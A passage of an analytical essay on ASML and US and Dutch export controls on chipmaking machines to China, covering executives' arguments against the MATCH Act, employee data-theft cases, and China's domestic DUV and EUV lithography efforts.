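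His successor, Fouquet, at first questioned American motives. *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"* (van Gerven, 2024), drawing on Reuters' coverage, reports that he told an investor conference in September 2024 that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case for them was "getting harder and harder" to make. That same month he forecast that Chinese firms would reach 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres with DUV machines, though not economically. This forecast weakens his point about security, because it gives a government worried about military uses a reason to restrict those machines.

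By 22 October 2024 Fouquet expected further American pressure. "The question is what is right for the Netherlands?" he said in Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024), and he asked the same about Europe.

Fouquet returned to Wennink's argument in 2026, with the MATCH Act before Congress. Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) reported one such warning in May. He gave the Financial Times a fuller version in September, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in Chinese in *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026). Fouquet accepted that governments might restrict some technologies for obvious and legitimate reasons. But if they went too far, he said, their targets would lose hope of buying what they needed, develop their own technology faster and eventually become strong competitors. He was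 therefore objecting to the extent of the controls, and he left room for the ban on EUV.

Dassen told reporters on 14 October 2026, when ASML published its third-quarter results, that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. He also said that it might lead Chinese companies to illegally copy Western technology faster, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). He complained that the bill would restrict technology that was eleven years old, while China was importing considerable numbers of 3 and 4 nanometre chips. He hoped that American politicians would see after the November elections that the bill was a bad idea.

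At about the same time, Fouquet played down the Chinese competition. The Chinese business magazine Caixin's report on the results, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), quoted him as saying that China's lithography makers posed no competitive threat because they had made no marked progress and lacked motivation. His statement and Dassen's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a proven machine from ASML has little reason to risk its production on a domestic one. Domestic makers therefore have few customers and miss the experience of running their machines in a working factory. A ban would force chipmakers to buy from them, giving domestic makers the motivation Fouquet said they lacked.

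### ASML's interest and the reply to its argument

*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, which is most of what the company expects to earn in China this year. ASML's two messages also suit their audiences: investors want to hear that no rival is close, and legislators may hesitate if they think a ban would create one. The argument may still be true, and ASML's managers know their Chinese customers better than most officials do. But they have no comparable reason to publicise evidence that controls work.

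The immediate loss might be smaller than $9 billion. Some customers are already discussing purchases for 2029 and 2030, so ASML could probably sell some of the immersion machines to other buyers, much as Wennink said of the EUV machine in 2020. The servicing income would be harder to replace, because the machines are in China.

Those who want tighter controls can reply that China did not need a ban to start building its own machines. Sterling and Vifflin described a multi-year Chinese programme to reduce dependence on imported chips. If Beijing intends to replace ASML anyway, continued sales may slow the effort a little, but they equip Chinese factories in the meantime. Supporters of tighter controls can also point to EUV. The Netherlands had not allowed any EUV exports to China for five years when Fouquet said in July 2024 that China would struggle to recreate the technology. But DUV machines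 are much easier to copy, so a ban on them might produce a rival sooner.

The disagreement depends largely on how many machines a ban would keep out of China each year and how many extra machines Chinese makers would build because of it. China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, according to TrendForce, while the main domestic programme aims for about 20 immersion machines in 2027. Even if a ban doubled that output, Chinese chipmakers would have far fewer new machines that year than they imported in 2025, although the import figure may include simpler models that the bill would still allow. The balance could change in the 2030s if domestic makers matched ASML in quality and volume. A legislator who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most can therefore accept all of Dassen's predictions and still vote for the bill.

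Dassen's other two points have similar answers. The age of a machine matters less than what a chipmaker can do with it, and Fouquet himself says Chinese firms can do a lot with DUV machines. The imported 3 and 4 nanometre chips do show an inconsistency in Western policy, because a company that can buy them does not need a domestic factory to make them. But a company that imports chips depends on a foreign supplier, and a government can stop future sales, whereas a lithography machine can keep producing chips for many years. The defence package may restrict both the chips and the machines.

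## Data theft and China's own lithography machines

When Dassen warned in October 2026 that the MATCH Act might encourage illegal copying, ASML had already reported two thefts of information by employees, both with links to China.

### XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

VOA reported that in 2015 employees of Brion, an ASML software subsidiary in Silicon Valley, left with "large files" on memory sticks. The files contained source code for process window enhancement, software that adjusts a chip's mask so the pattern still prints correctly when focus or exposure varies slightly. The code went to XTAL, a local start-up. ASML sued, and in November 2018 a jury in Santa Clara found that XTAL had misappropriated its trade secrets.

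Yu Zongchang, an engineer at ASML until 2012, founded XTAL in 2014 along with a Beijing company, Dongfang Jingyuan, according to Asia Times. According to court transcripts cited by the Taipei Times (2023), an engineer allegedly took the complete code of crucial ASML software, 2 million lines in all, and passed some of it to employees of both companies.

On 11 April 2019 Het Financieele Dagblad described the case as Chinese espionage. ASML (2019) rejected the label the same day, and Wennink blamed "a handful of our own employees". In a board statement six days later, ASML (2019) explained that XTAL had planned to sell a competing product to an ASML customer in South Korea that had also invested in XTAL. ASML had found no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement and concluded that the thieves wanted to enrich themselves. It considered the loss immaterial because the software brought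 in less than 1% of its revenue and XTAL never completed the South Korean deal.

The South Korean customer is good evidence that the theft was not part of a state project to equip Chinese factories, since such a project would hardly begin by selling software in South Korea, but it does not show what happened to the code afterwards. In early 2022 ASML warned that Dongfang Jingyuan was marketing products in China that might infringe its rights, and urged customers not to help. By then Chinese officials regarded the company as one of the country's most promising technology ventures, according to an article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dongfang Jingyuan raised another 1 billion yuan that November. The Chinese government may therefore have supported a company that gained from the theft, even if it had no part in the theft itself.

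### The former employee in China

ASML disclosed in its *Annual Report 2022*, published in February 2023, that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology. ASML did not describe the data. People familiar with the case said he had taken it from Teamcenter, a system ASML's staff use to share technical information, including details of its lithography machines. The Taipei Times reported that he took no hardware.

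ASML said the theft was probably not material to its business, but it informed the authorities because "certain export control regulations may have been violated". A loss is material if it is large enough to matter to investors, but an employee can break export rules by passing on a file even if ASML never loses a sale, because the rules cover technical data about controlled machines as well as the machines themselves.

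It was unclear whether the data could help anyone build a lithography machine, according to SCMP's *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML says ex-employee in China stole proprietary tech*. Tom's Hardware's *Former ASML Employee Took Stolen Company Secrets to Huawei, Says Report* reported that Wennink told investors the data was "one piece of a puzzle you don't have the box for".

The evidence of state involvement is stronger here than in the XTAL case. *Ex-ASML Employee Accused of Data Theft Is Being Probed for Ties* (Robertson, Koc and Strohm, 2023) cites two people familiar with ASML's investigation, who said that the man may have had links to a Chinese state-sponsored organisation and had taken the data for it. In October 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that he had gone to work for Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-ASML Staff Accused of Theft Went to Work for Huawei, NRC Says*. His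 new job does not prove that Huawei ordered the theft or received the files.

Schreinemacher called the case "very worrying", and three weeks later she announced the Dutch controls on DUV machines. The Netherlands had already agreed to new restrictions in January, before ASML disclosed the theft, so the theft does not explain the controls.

### Aishengna's immersion machines

A company with ASML's drawings would still have to make the lenses, the light source and the moving stages, and get them to work together. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

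Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company had taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

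Sterling published an analysis of what this meant for ASML on the same day, crediting The Information with the first report. He compared the Chinese plans with the 131 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2025. Five machines are about 4% of that number, and 20 are about 15%. ASML's shares still fell about 10% in two days, cutting its market value by more than €60 billion. That is almost seven times the revenue ASML expects from China this year, so investors were either overreacting or worried about much more than the next few years. JPMorgan analysts thought the damage would be limited even in the medium term. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the Swiss bank Swissquote thought a Chinese competitor could become a "nightmare scenario" if it broke ASML's hold on the DUV market.

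Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chip factories were testing them. If so, the company had reached its delivery target for the year by July. But it was not yet clear that the machines could make chips in volume.

Claims about Chinese lithography call for some caution. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes how Chinese media celebrated an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou as an alternative to ASML's machines. Electron-beam machines draw a pattern line by line, which is far too slow for mass production. Aishengna, by contrast, has no website and has published nothing about its operations, so outsiders cannot check how well its machines perform.

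The available comparisons suggest that China's machines are far behind ASML's. All About Industries reported that the Chinese machines were said to be comparable to an ASML system introduced in 2008, which would put them behind even the eleven-year-old technology that Dassen wants to keep selling in China. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gave 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine that can make 7 nanometre chips. He also noted that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. A factory with Chinese machines would therefore probably still depend on foreign materials.

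### Why a chipmaker might buy a weaker machine

A lithography machine has to print thousands of wafers accurately, at high speed and with few stoppages. A machine with 80% of ASML's speed, 80% of its running time and 80% of its yield would produce only about 51% as many good chips (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The factory would need almost twice as many machines for the same output and would waste more wafers. Sterling pointed out that ASML improved the yield and speed of its DUV machines over two decades, overtaking Nikon and Canon. Aishengna's engineers can learn from what ASML did, but they still have to find and correct the faults of their own design in working factories.

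A chipmaker would normally reject a slower Chinese machine because each chip would cost more. Sterling explained that export controls change this calculation. An ASML machine is worth less to a Chinese buyer if the United States may later block the spare parts and engineers that keep it running. A Chinese machine with reliable local support could then produce more chips over its lifetime, even though it is slower. The buyer can also switch gradually, printing the finest layers of a chip on ASML machines and trying out the domestic ones on coarser layers, where errors do less harm.

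The Information named SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the expected customers. The MATCH Act targets all three, so they have particular reason to fear losing ASML's support. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, told Sterling that "for Chinese customers it may be this or nothing" and that Chinese firms already doubted whether they could rely on Dutch technology in the long run.

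### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Chinese engineers are also trying to build an EUV machine, which Chinese chipmakers cannot buy. On 17 December 2025, Potkin reported in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not yet made a working chip. Most of the account came from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

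According to these sources, former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. China began an aggressive campaign in 2019 to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera filmed each desk.

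ASML has limited ways to prevent this. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and went on working in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents that Potkin cited.

The team got parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying components on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. Optics remained the main weakness, because the researchers struggled to obtain anything like the systems Zeiss makes for ASML.

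The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML completed its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. The Chinese team may move faster because it has a finished product to copy and people who worked on it. But making a few working chips is much easier than producing millions at an acceptable yield. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported in July 2026 that most industry experts thought the 2028 goal unrealistic and that a fully functional Chinese EUV machine could be a decade away. The experts conceded that China was progressing faster than they had expected.

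### The suspicion that China has an ASML machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives that one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China. His department did not answer when asked for proof. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), other senior officials said anonymously that they had indications of exports of EUV-related equipment but declined to share the evidence because it was sensitive.

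ASML denied this and told American officials that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had built, including 26 decommissioned ones, and that none was in China. It also said that only its own staff could transport the machines and that it monitored them online. Sjoerdsma told The Economist on 2 July that the Dutch government was not investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate.

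ASML's count of its machines is the strongest part of its defence, because American officials could refute it by identifying a missing machine. Its argument that a machine could not run without ASML's servicing is somewhat weaker now that former ASML engineers are working in Shenzhen. Even so, many industry experts told The Economist that a whole machine was highly unlikely to have reached China.

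Some of them thought that components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. This would fit Potkin's report that the graduates in Shenzhen were working on EUV components. It would not contradict ASML's denial, which covered what the company itself had shipped. An inventory of complete machines cannot account for every part that a supplier made or a customer replaced. The Americans may therefore be right that some EUV equipment reached China, even if no whole machine did.

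### Whether the controls speed up Chinese development

Van der Lugt told Sterling that the American controls had "successfully created a business case" for lithography machines made in China. She added that this was the result of the controls, though not their purpose.

The Chinese government wanted China to make its own lithography machines before the export controls began. SMEE was founded in 2002 and grew out of a state research project. But before 2023 its best machine was suited to the 90 nanometre generation of chips, which leading manufacturers had reached around 2004. Two decades of state support had not produced a machine that could replace ASML's. Chinese chipmakers kept buying from ASML, and China's order for an EUV machine in 2018 shows that they wanted its most advanced product too.

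The timing of the later projects supports van der Lugt but does not prove her right. China's recruitment campaign began in 2019, when the United States was pressing the Dutch over EUV and put Huawei on its trade blacklist. Huawei now coordinates much of the EUV project. Aishengna was founded two months after the Dutch published their DUV order. But Yuliangsheng, which according to All About Industries developed the technology behind Aishengna's machines, had started about a year earlier. The Dutch order therefore cannot have started that work, though it may have helped secure money and customers for production.

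Export controls can increase demand for Chinese lithography machines while making them harder to build, because they deny the makers parts they need. Three people told Potkin that the restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Two of them had close knowledge of the EUV project and no obvious reason to praise American policy.

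China remains well behind in both chips and machines. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (May 2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC. In March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese companies called their country's chip-tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for national consolidation, so they had a reason to stress the industry's weakness, but Aishengna's small production plans are consistent with their description.

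Van der Lugt is probably right that the controls made Chinese lithography more attractive to customers. It is less certain that they brought a competitive machine closer, because they also withheld optics and other parts. Repeat orders would be better evidence than the first deliveries. If SMIC or CXMT tests Aishengna's machines and then orders more while it can still buy from ASML, fear of losing ASML as a supplier or confidence in the Chinese product will have outweighed the higher cost per chip.
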